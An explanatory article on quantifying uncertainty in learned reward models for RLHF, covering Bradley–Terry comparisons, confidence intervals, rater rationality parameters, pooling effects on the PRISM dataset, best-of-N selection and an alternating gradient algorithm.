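# Uncertainty in Learned Reward Models: Confidence Intervals, Differences in Rater Rationality and Best-of-N Selection

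## Reward models, human comparisons and best-of-N selection

A reward model assigns a score to a prompt and a response. Developers of language models fit it to human judgements about which of two responses is better. They use the score to train a language model, or to pick the best of several responses that the model has generated. The score is an estimate of the true reward, which is how good people consider the response to be and cannot be observed directly. The estimate may be too high or too low because the judgements are few and come from people of unequal reliability. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) derived confidence intervals for such scores while also estimating how reliable different people are. They used the intervals to choose among candidate responses.

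Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys RLHF from a statistical perspective and describes three stages. First, developers train a language model to imitate human-written responses. Next, they collect comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. The second stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct answer to imitate.

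In 2026, some rewards come from programs instead of human comparisons. A program that can check a response, such as a mathematical answer or a piece of code, can supply the reward, often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Liu, Shi and Sun regard such rewards as a complement to learned ones because a checker measures a narrow kind of quality, while helpfulness, safety, tone and style still depend on human judgement. A checker's reward has little noise but may be rare, so the hard part is finding responses that earn it, whereas a reward based on comparisons has to be estimated.

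### From a choice to a score

One prompt in a public dataset asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater (the person comparing the responses) preferred GPT-4's. The record used to fit a reward model consists of the prompt, the two responses and that choice.

To get from choices to scores, statisticians need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. If response a has true reward r(a) and response b has true reward r(b), then

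P(rater prefers a to b) = μ(Δ), with Δ = r(a) − r(b) and μ(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)).

If the reward difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the rater picks the better response 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

This curve can be derived from assumptions about how a rater chooses, as Liu, Lu and Sun do for their version of the model. A rater's impression of each response equals its reward plus a random disturbance, and the rater picks the response with the higher impression. If the disturbances are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing a is exactly μ(Δ). This basic form of the model treats all raters as equally reliable, an assumption that their paper drops.

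The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine the zero point, and a score of 1.4 means little until someone chooses a zero point by convention. The size of a unit is meaningful, though, because a response that scores one unit higher than another always has a 73% probability of being preferred.

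A reward model must also score responses that no rater has judged. The simplest way is to use a linear reward. A language model turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers just before its final layer, and removing that layer makes the model output this list, called the feature vector φ. Liu, Lu and Sun used OPT-1.3b, a small open model from 2022, whose feature vector has 2,048 entries, compared with 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. The reward, θ·φ, is the sum of the features after each is multiplied by a weight. The features stay fixed, so only the weights θ are unknown.

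For a comparison between a and b, let z = φ(a) − φ(b) be the difference between the two feature vectors. The reward difference is θ·z, and the probability that the rater prefers a is μ(θ·z). Write y = 1 if the rater chose a and y = 0 if the rater chose b. Maximum likelihood picks the weights under which the recorded choices were most probable, which means maximising

Σ [ y log μ(θ·z) + (1 − y) log(1 − μ(θ·z)) ]

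over all comparisons. This is ordinary logistic regression with feature differences as inputs and no intercept. A computer solves it by small steps. For each comparison it takes the gap y − μ(θ·z) between what happened and what the current weights predict, and moves the weights along z in proportion. If the current weights give a a 73% chance and the rater does choose a, the gap is 0.27 and the push is mild. If the rater chooses b, the gap is −0.73 and the push is nearly three times as strong in the opposite direction.

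Many reward models used in practice are not linear in this sense. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on the same objective, so the features change along with the weights. The linear case matters here because its uncertainty is mathematically tractable.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and coverage

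An invented example with a single feature shows how uncertain a fitted weight can be (we calculated the figures ourselves). Suppose 100 raters each compare two responses whose feature difference is z = 1, and 73 prefer the first. Maximum likelihood sets μ(θ) = 0.73, which gives θ ≈ 0.99. Another 100 raters might have split 68 to 32, or 79 to 21, which would have changed the estimate. The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples of the same size. In practice we have only one sample and must estimate the standard error from it. Here the formula is 1/√(n·p·(1 − p)), with n = 100 and p = 0.73, which gives about 0.23.

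A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. For large samples, the standard 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 0.55 to 1.44. The data are therefore compatible with a true preference rate between about 63% and 81%.

A procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, though any single interval either contains it or doesn't. The actual percentage, called coverage, may fall short of 95% if the assumptions fail or the sample is too small for the approximation. Coverage can be measured only when the true value is known, as in a simulation. Liu, Lu and Sun fixed the true parameters and ran 2,000 simulated trials with 600 comparisons each. Their 95% intervals for the parameters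 contained the true values 95.2% of the time on average. With real raters, nobody knows the true reward, so trust in an interval has to rest on the assumptions behind it.

More data narrow the interval. If 400 raters had split in the same proportion, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from 0.77 to 1.22. But even if the weight were known exactly, about 27 of the next 100 raters would choose the response with the lower reward, because the Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as random, with probabilities set by the difference in reward.

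Statisticians call the uncertainty that comes from limited data epistemic and the randomness of each judgement aleatoric. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, separates the two by treating the reward of a response as a fixed number. All the randomness is then in the rater's choice, and any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead let the reward itself vary at random around a mean. This flattens the curve μ, so the same average difference in reward produces choices closer to 50–50.

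Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty leads to mistakes. A predicted preference of 50% may mean that thousands of comparisons have shown two responses to be equally good, or that the data contain nothing similar to either of them. The point estimate is the same in both cases, and only an interval lets a developer tell them apart. A developer can also be almost certain that one response has the higher reward and still be unable to predict which one the next rater will choose.

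### The PRISM dataset

Liu, Lu and Sun fitted their reward model to PRISM, a dataset that, unusually, records who the raters are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the online work platform Prolific in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey covering age, gender, education, employment, religion, ethnicity, location and experience with language models. Participants then talked with models about topics they chose, though some conversations had to concern their values or a controversial issue.

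Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The conversation then continued with only the top-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored responses, each linked to a participant's profile.

Liu, Lu and Sun converted the scores into comparisons by keeping only the opening turn, pairing up the responses to each prompt and marking the higher-scored one as preferred, which gave 42,306 pairs. Four responses yield six pairs, so one rater's reaction to one prompt can enter the data six times. The conversion also discards the size of the difference between scores, so 51 against 50 counts as much as 95 against 5. However, it avoids a weakness of sliders that Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, which is that one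 person's 70 may not equal another's.

Kirk and colleagues list other limits. The sample leans towards white, Western and educated people, and they instructed the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, so the data contain few long responses. Raters also disagreed about which model was best. In the US sample, even the model that raters would most often choose from an opening set of four would be chosen only 45% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single reward function for everybody, which is an approximation on data like these.

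### Best-of-N and the gold reward model

A fitted reward model can improve responses without further training of the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If the candidates' true rewards were normally distributed and the scores were perfect, the best of 20 would on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 about 2.6 (own calculation). Real scores contain errors, so a response can score highly because it is good or because an error raised its score.

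Testing a selection rule requires people to judge the responses it selects, which is expensive, particularly when the effects are small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the substitute for human judges that most later experiments use. It treated the scores of one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the truth and called it the gold reward model. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were fitted to nine tenths of these labels, and the rest were kept for testing. Each smaller model then selected one of N responses, and the gold model scored the selected response. As N increased, the gold score first rose and later fell, an effect called over-optimisation.

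*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with current open models. The gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and the fitted reward models have between 0.6 and 4 billion. The researchers sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. In some runs they sampled the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which is closer to how people behave than a judge who never errs.

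A gold reward model makes an experiment affordable and repeatable, but it replaces human opinion with another model's score. How much this matters depends on the design. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold model also supplied the training labels, so the small models were estimating the same score later used to evaluate them. Liu, Lu and Sun instead trained their reward model on data from PRISM's human raters. They then used an unrelated model, Eurus-RM-7B, to score the responses that the reward model selected from up to 128 candidates for each of 805 prompts. They cite earlier evidence that Eurus scores correlate strongly with human preferences. Even so, a low gold score in this design can mean that the fitted model estimated badly, or that Eurus's scores reflect different preferences from those of PRISM's raters.

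### Two decisions that need an interval

Liu, Lu and Sun motivate their confidence intervals with two practical decisions. One is whether one response is really better than another. In one example, their reward model scored two film reviews by different language models 0.494 and 0.472. The first review ranks higher, but the scores alone don't show whether the gap of 0.022 reflects quality or chance in which raters judged which responses. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore test the hypothesis that the true difference is zero, and reject it only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. If the interval contains zero, the data do not settle which review is better, and they record a tie.

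The other decision is which of N candidates to return. "Undecided" is not a useful result here, because the user is waiting for an answer. Suppose one candidate has an estimated reward of 1.4 with a standard error of 0.5, and another has 1.2 with a standard error of 0.1 (invented figures). Ordinary best-of-N returns the first. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are about 0.4 and 1.0, so a rule that ranks candidates by the lower end returns the second. Its estimated reward is 0.2 lower, but this choice reduces the risk of relying on a score based on little evidence.

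## What rater rationality means and what ignoring it does

The Bradley–Terry model gives every rater the same chance of recognising the better response. Some raters read both responses closely and others click through to finish the task, so Liu and colleagues multiply the reward difference by a number β, the rater's rationality:

P(rater prefers a to b) = μ(βΔ), with Δ = r(a) − r(b).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For the same difference, a rater with β above 1 is more likely to choose the better response, while a rater with β = 0 chooses at random however large the difference is. A rater with negative β tends to choose the worse response, and does so more often as the difference grows. The table gives the probability of choosing the better response (own calculation).

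| Rationality | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| β = −1 | 27% | 12% | 5% |

A rater with β = 2 who faces a reward difference Δ of 1 behaves exactly like a rater with β = 1 who faces a difference of 2. Choices reveal only the product βΔ, which causes most of the problems with ignoring β.

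"Rationality" here measures how closely a rater's choices follow one particular reward function, so a thoughtful person whose preferences differ from that function can have a low β.

### Two derivations of the model

Liu and colleagues take the model from choice modelling, a field of economics and marketing that infers what people value from what they pick. They credit it to Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010). *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows people to differ both in the weights they put on a product's attributes and in scale, which is how strongly those weights affect their choices relative to chance. Liu and colleagues' reward model keeps only the differences in scale.

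Adding rater rationality β to the derivation of the Bradley–Terry model from noisy impressions only changes a rater's impression of a response from r + ε to βr + ε, where ε is random noise. The probability that the rater prefers one response to another then becomes μ(βΔ). Dividing the impressions by a positive β gives r + ε/β and doesn't change which response wins, so a rater with β = 2 perceives the true reward with half as much noise as a rater with β = 1.

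This interpretation fails when β is negative, because no amount of noise makes a person systematically wrong. A negative β needs another explanation, such as a misread instruction, sabotage or opposite tastes.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the same formula without assuming any noise. They consider a person who settles for an option whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best available. They model this person's choices with the maximum-entropy distribution that fits this description, which assumes the least beyond the margin. The person then picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where a wider margin means a smaller β. With two options, the formula reduces to μ(βΔ). The paper applies it to many kinds of human feedback to robots, from demonstrations to switching the robot off, and comparisons are the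 simplest case. We cannot tell from choices alone whether a rater with low β perceives the rewards poorly or perceives them well and settles for less.

Each probability depends only on the product of β and the reward, so the units of reward are arbitrary. Doubling all rewards and halving every β leaves each probability unchanged, as Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*. A reward difference of 1 therefore means a 73% preference only for a rater whose β is 1. The sign is also arbitrary, because reversing the sign of every reward and every β changes nothing. Something other than the raters' choices has to fix the units and the sign. Liu and colleagues fix both by specifying part of the rationality function in advance.

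### What β may depend on

The simplest version gives each rater a fixed β. Shejole and colleagues restrict β to values from −1 to 1, where 1 represents a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, 0 a spammer who answers at random, and −1 an adversary. Estimating a fixed β requires enough comparisons from each rater. Liu and colleagues took 42,306 pairs from PRISM, about 28 per participant (own calculation).

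Liu and colleagues instead make β a function of the rater's profile. They write β as a known function of the profile plus a weighted sum of profile features such as age or gender, and estimate the weights from all raters' choices together. Even a rater who has judged only one pair therefore gets a β. But two raters with the same recorded profile get the same β, though one may be diligent and the other careless. The idea of explaining scale by personal characteristics also appears in an earlier essay on consumer choice, *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*.

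One person can also be reliable on some questions and not on others. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β separately for each comparison. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people think it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A language model reads each comparison and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias of this kind. The rationality is then

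β = μ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k sets how steeply β falls. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a D of 0.2 gives β = 0.95 and a D of 0.8 gives β = 0.05 (own calculation). The formula can silence a suspect choice but never reverse it, because β stays between 0 and 1.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with a known correct answer, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. They report that a language model trained with the adjustment chose unbiased answers more often than one trained without it. Strictly speaking, their β is a weight on the data, because it depends on which response the rater chose. If one choice gets β = 0.95 and the opposite choice gets 0.05, the model's probabilities for the two outcomes no longer add to 1.

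Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, take a different approach, known as Crowd-BT. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, and with probability 1 − q the rater follows its reverse:

P(rater prefers a to b) = q μ(Δ) + (1 − q) μ(−Δ).

Here q = ½ means random choice and q = 0 means complete reversal. Crowd-BT differs noticeably from μ(βΔ) on easy comparisons. A Crowd-BT rater with q = 0.9 picks the better response 68% of the time when Δ = 1, and so does a rater with β = 0.78. When Δ = 5, the Crowd-BT rater still errs in about 11% of cases, while the other errs in only 2% (own calculation). Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button or misread the question, however easy the comparison, and β suits raters who struggle with close calls.

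### Pooling compresses large differences

A reward model that ignores rationality treats every choice as if β were 1. Suppose half the raters have β = 2, the other half have β = 0, and both halves judge every pair. When the true difference is 1, the first half pick the better response 88% of the time and the second half 50%, so the better response wins 69% of all comparisons. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates the difference as 0.80 from that 69%. It estimates a true difference of 2 as 1.05 and a true difference of 3 as 1.09 (own calculation). Because the raters with β = 0 choose at random, no response can win more than 75% of comparisons, however good it is, and 75% corresponds to a difference of 1.10.

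If every rater had β = 0.5, all differences would halve, which is only a change of units. A mixture of raters shrinks large differences more than small ones and makes the differences inconsistent with each other. Suppose three responses have true rewards 3, 2 and 0. The gaps between neighbouring responses appear as 0.80 and 1.05, which add up to 1.85, but comparing the first response directly with the last gives a gap of 1.09. No set of scores fits all three gaps. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit puts the neighbouring gaps at 0.58 and 0.80 (own calculation).

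The order of the three responses is still right, and ordinary best-of-N uses only the order. A rule that subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each score is more vulnerable to errors in the gaps between scores, because the size of those gaps determines how much uncertainty is enough to change the winner.

### When pooling reverses the order

The ranking itself can be wrong when different raters judge different pairs. Suppose reliable raters (β = 2) compare A with B, and A's true reward is 1 higher than B's. Unreliable raters (β = 0.5) compare C with B, and C's true reward is 2 higher than B's. The first group prefers A with probability μ(2), and the second prefers C with probability μ(1). A fit that assumes β = 1 for everyone puts A 2 units above B and C 1 unit above B, so it ranks A over C even though C is truly better.

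The fitted scores reproduce both percentages exactly, so a developer cannot detect the mistake from the choices. More comparisons would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values, until the developer could be almost certain that A is better than C.

Pooling does preserve the order under some conditions, and a theorem about reward models explains why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that if raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random and data are unlimited, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the others, which voting theory calls the Borda count. The equations in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) show the reason. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, apart from a small correction for the penalty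 that keeps scores finite.

Suppose that no rater has a negative β, some have a positive one, and every pair gets the same mix of raters. The chance that a response beats a given opponent then rises with its true reward. If raters also compare all pairs equally often, its average win rate rises with its true reward too, so the fitted rewards rank the responses in their true order.

The estimated order can be wrong even when every compared pair has the same mix of raters, if some pairs are never compared. In this example, the raters are again a half-and-half mixture of β = 2 and β = 0, and A, C and D are truly better than B by 3, 2 and 1. Raters compare only A with B, C with D, and D with B. A's estimated lead over B is only 1.09. C's lead over B is the sum of two steps of 1, each estimated as 0.80, so C is estimated to be 1.60 above B and wrongly ranks above A (own calculation).

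The other conditions matter as well. If 70 of 100 raters have β = 0.5 and the other 30 have β = −2, a response that is better by 1 wins only 47% of the time (own calculation), because the smaller group chooses the worse response more consistently than the larger group chooses the better one. The argument also assumes that each response can have its own score. A linear reward computes every score from one set of weights, so its predicted win rates need not match the observed rates for each response.

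PRISM does not meet these conditions. Each pair has a single rater rather than a common mix of raters. Participants also chose their own topics, and people of different ages, religions or educations may well choose different ones. The rater's profile may therefore depend on the prompt, although Liu and colleagues argue that in applications to language models it is independent of the prompt and responses. If one group is both less reliable and more interested in certain topics, a pooled fit will understate reward differences on those topics.

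### Raters who want different things

So far, all raters have shared one true reward and differed only in how well they followed it. Suppose instead that 62% of raters firmly prefer response a and 38% firmly prefer response b. Raters who all agree that a is better by 1, but have β = 0.5, would also choose a 62% of the time. Anonymous choices between these two responses are not enough to distinguish the two populations.

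Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater received or random noise. They show that the fitted reward model still ranks responses by their average reward across contexts when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every response, but it may not when people's interests differ.

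Their example is a college admissions assistant for high school students. Information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, matters greatly to a minority and mildly annoys the rest. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of students value the information at +10 and 80% at −1. The average is +1.2, so including it does more good than harm. But responses that mention the grant lose 80% of comparisons, so they get a lower fitted reward. This happens because a comparison records which response a person prefers and only indirectly how much they care.

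Ranking by average win rate can also rank first a response that would lose a direct vote, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, with no noise. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A, and the reward model scores B highest (own calculation).

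Pooled preferences can even form a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each two thirds of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each of these win rates requires a reward difference of 0.69, so the differences around the cycle would add up to 2.08. But for any set of scores, they must add up to zero. Differences in rationality alone cannot produce such a cycle if no β is negative, because every majority then favours the response with the higher true reward. A cycle too strong to be due to chance is therefore evidence that raters disagree about what is good, or that some of them tend to choose the response with the lower reward.

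Dong and colleagues also found that richer features do not solve this problem. More features let a reward model tell more responses apart, which improves the fit, but they also reveal more circular preferences, which no single score can represent. On three datasets of real preferences, an intermediate number of features often fitted best.

### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

Procaccia and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the average reward of raters with different rewards from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data and only two raters. For any algorithm and any limit on its error, there are two raters for whom the error exceeds that limit.

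Suppose two raters supply equally many choices between two responses, and the first response wins 60% of the time. This is consistent with both raters valuing it 0.41 more than the second, which makes the average difference 0.41. It is also consistent with one rater valuing it 10 more and the other 1.39 less, which makes the average about 4.3 (own calculation). Once a rater is almost certain to choose the first response, a stronger preference hardly changes their choices, so the average can grow without limit while the data stay almost the same.

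Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask what a single language model should aim for when its users belong to types with different rewards. They show that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a well-defined goal. This is because comparisons don't determine the zero point of each type's reward. Shifting one type's zero point can change which model is best for the least satisfied type, but not which model maximizes a weighted sum. Weighting each person equally gives the average reward. They also prove that one cannot learn even the ranking of responses by average reward without information about the raters.

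They then study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO also ranks responses by average win rate, and they note that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user assign rewards to three responses. The first type assigns 6, 1 and 4, and the second assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average reward, at 5. DPO ranks the second response highest when the third makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, but it ranks the first above the second when that share rises to 4%.

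The same example shows how rationality and values interact. When all three responses are sampled equally often and every rater has β = 1, the fit ranks the first response above the second. Halving every rater's β reverses that ranking. A common β only rescales the fitted reward when all raters share one reward, but it can change which response ranks higher when their rewards differ. This happens because a lower β keeps choice probabilities further from 0 and 1, so strong preferences count for more.

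### One reward with varying β, or several rewards

A model with one shared reward and a separate β for each rater can represent disagreement only by giving a rater a lower β. Suppose most raters want accurate, brief responses, with a weight of 1 on each feature. A minority, too small to shift the fitted weights, values accuracy just as much but prefers long answers, so its weights are 1 and −1. Both groups are equally careful. If the two features vary independently and equally across comparisons, the minority's choices agree with the majority's reward no more often than chance, and the β that fits them best is exactly 0 (own derivation). A group with both weights reversed gets β = −1.

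These labels affect the fitted reward because, during fitting, each comparison moves the weights by an amount proportional to β. A rater with β = 0 has no influence. For a rater with β = −1 the movement reverses, so choosing b counts as evidence for a. A dissenting group's preferences would then make the reward model more confident in the majority's view. If β depends on the profile, the label also applies to everyone who shares the group's recorded characteristics, including people who agree with the majority. Liu and colleagues describe raters with zero or negative β as non-expert or even adversarial, but the equations support only the weaker claim that these raters' choices do not follow the fitted reward.

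There is still a good case for a single reward, partly because some questions have answers that do not depend on taste. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, contrast asking which smartphone company is the biggest with asking which is best at making phones. A rater who answers the first question wrongly has made a mistake, and it is sensible to give less weight to raters who make many mistakes. A developer may also have to serve users whose type is unknown. Shirali and colleagues, though critical of pooling, allow that one policy for everybody can be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

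The other argument for fitting one β per rater, or a handful of profile weights, is that it takes far less data. With about 28 pairs per participant, PRISM has too little data to estimate 2,048 separate weights for each of 1,500 people. Park and colleagues propose methods between these options. One learns a short list of features shared by all raters, then estimates a few personal weights on those features. Another sorts raters into clusters and fits one reward model to each. Using fewer clusters gives each model more data but merges people who disagree. A developer who needs a single score can then combine the separate rewards by an explicit rule, instead of leaving the combination to the fitting procedure.

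Before reward models existed, choice modellers had already studied whether differences in scale or in preferences matter more in practice. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) compared models of consumer choice with and without each kind of difference. Leaving out differences in preferences seriously affected estimates such as willingness to pay, while leaving out differences in scale may have mattered much less. The paper concludes cautiously and calls for further studies, and consumer choice is very different from judging chatbot answers, but the result suggests that a model that corrects only for rationality may correct the smaller of two problems.

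Researchers can at least detect disagreement within a reward model's data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted models that give each response a distribution of rewards instead of a single number, with the spread representing hidden context. Unlike a standard error, this spread need not shrink to zero as data accumulate. They used a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A version that estimated a mean and variance for each response attributed 11% of the variation in reward to hidden context when trained on the helpfulness half, 23% on the harmlessness half and 47% on the two combined, even though the training data did not indicate that raters had followed two different instructions.

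Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make a reward model less likely to prefer harmful answers. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model fitted to the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The figure was 13% for a model that assigned probabilities to a range of possible rewards for each response and ranked responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

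Asking raters to judge the same pair twice would separate noise from values more directly. A rater with β = 0 would contradict the first answer half the time, while a rater with consistent but different values would repeat it. The PRISM comparisons cannot show this difference because Liu and colleagues constructed them from slider scores, so a rater who prefers a to b and b to c always prefers a to c. A careless participant therefore looks as consistent as a careful one, and a low β estimated from these pairs shows only that the rater's choices fit the common reward badly.

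## Estimating rewards and rationality together

Choices reveal only the product βΔ, so doubling all rewards and halving every β fits the data equally well. A method that estimates both therefore needs an extra rule to set the units and the sign.

Liu and colleagues write the rationality of a rater with profile x as

β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ·ψ(x).

Here ψ(x) is a list of profile features with unknown weights γ, and ψ₀ is a known function. Doubling every β would require replacing ψ₀(x) with 2ψ₀(x), which the formula does not allow. In the PRISM fit, ψ₀ is the first profile feature, so that feature's coefficient is fixed at 1 and the data determine the others.

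Liu and colleagues require that ψ₀ not be zero everywhere, but this alone does not fix the scale. If ψ₀ equals a weighted sum of the other features, their free weights can cancel it and leave the scale undetermined (own derivation). This happens easily with categorical features. If a profile has a 0-or-1 indicator for every age group and every gender, each set adds up to 1, so any age indicator equals the sum of the gender indicators minus the other age indicators. Leaving out a reference group for each characteristic avoids the problem. The paper's later assumption that an information matrix is positive definite also rules it out.

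Fixing a coefficient at +1 also fixes the sign of every reward. If the first feature actually lowers β by 0.2, the fit has to multiply every β by −5 and every reward by −0.2 to turn that −0.2 into +1, and the resulting reward model ranks the worst response first (own derivation). Setting ψ₀ to the constant 1 would be safer, because the sign would then be wrong only if raters in the reference group tended to choose the worse response. With either constraint, a developer can check the sign by scoring a few pairs in which one response is obviously better.

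BoRaEM, the algorithm of Shejole and colleagues, leaves β free and normalises the rewards instead. After each round it shifts the rewards so that they average zero, divides them by their root-mean-square size, and multiplies every β by that same number. This fixes the scale of the rewards but not their sign, which depends on the starting point. Every rater starts at β = 0.8, which amounts to assuming that most raters are not adversaries. Shejole and colleagues report equal performance from starting values of β and −β. However, the two runs differ only in the signs of β and the rewards, so the negative start must end with the ranking reversed, and performance can be equal only if the evaluation corrects the sign (own derivation).

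### Why the joint fit is harder

If the rationality weights γ were known, β(x) would be too, and estimating the reward weights θ would be ordinary logistic regression with the feature differences z multiplied by β(x). If θ were known, estimating γ would also be logistic regression, with the profile features multiplied by the reward difference θ·z. In both cases the negative log-likelihood is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum.

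The loss is not jointly convex in θ and γ, because the likelihood depends on their product. Suppose one rater compares one pair and prefers a. The loss −log μ(βΔ) is 0.018 both when β = 2 and Δ = 2 and when β = −2 and Δ = −2, but it rises to 0.69 halfway between, at β = 0 and Δ = 0 (own calculation). The first solution describes a competent rater who chose the better response, and the second describes an adversary who chose the worse one. The fixed part of β(x) normally makes one solution fit better than the other, but an algorithm that starts near the worse-fitting solution can still get stuck there.

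### Alternating gradient descent

Liu and colleagues make use of the two convex halves. Their algorithm starts from initial values of θ and γ and repeats two steps T times. The first step moves the reward weights while the rationality weights stay fixed:

θ ← θ + η₁ · (1/n) Σ [y − μ(β(x) θ·z)] β(x) z.

The second step uses the new θ and moves the rationality weights:

γ ← γ + η₂ · (1/n) Σ [y − μ(β(x) θ·z)] (θ·z) ψ(x).

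The sums run over all n comparisons, y is 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and the learning rates η₁ and η₂ set the step sizes. The paper's printed algorithm has γ·ψ(x) in place of β(x). Taken literally, that would drop ψ₀ and make the scale undetermined again, so the formulas above use the full β(x), as the paper's likelihood does.

Both steps use the same gap between the actual choice and its predicted probability. Suppose a rater has β = 1.5 and the current weights score the first response 0.8 higher than the second. The predicted probability of choosing the first response is μ(1.2), or 77%. If the rater picks the second response, the gap is −0.77. The reward step multiplies the gap by 1.5 and moves θ by −1.15 along z, before the learning rate is applied. The rationality step multiplies it by 0.8 and moves γ by −0.61 along the rater's profile, ignoring the small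 change in θ between the steps (own calculation). The algorithm thus treats a surprising choice as evidence about both the responses and people with that profile. When the current weights score the two responses equally, the choice does not change γ.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with probability at least 1 − δ − 1/n,

‖θ_T − θ*‖² + ‖γ_T − γ*‖² ≤ ρᵀb² + c₁ log(1/δ) / ((1 − ρ)n).

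The left side is the total squared error of the weights after T rounds, where θ* and γ* are the true values. On the right, ρᵀb² is the optimisation error, where b bounds the error of the starting point. Because ρ lies between 0 and 1, each round removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining optimisation error. With ρ = 0.99, this term falls to about 0.00004b² after 1,000 rounds (own calculation). The other term is the statistical error, which is of order 1/n and remains however many rounds are run.

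The convergence theorem requires that the algorithm start close enough to the truth and that both profiles and responses vary enough. If a feature depends only on the prompt, it has the same value for both responses, so its weight cannot be estimated. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues likewise notes that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that change reward differences. For there to be enough variation, the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalues of two matrices, λ_φ for the responses and λ_ψ for the profiles, to be above zero.

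The remaining main condition limits the coupling between θ and γ, which is how far an error in one set of weights pushes the other set off target. Liu and colleagues measure it by

M = ‖E[ μ(1 − μ) β(x) (θ*·z) ψ(x) zᵀ ]‖,

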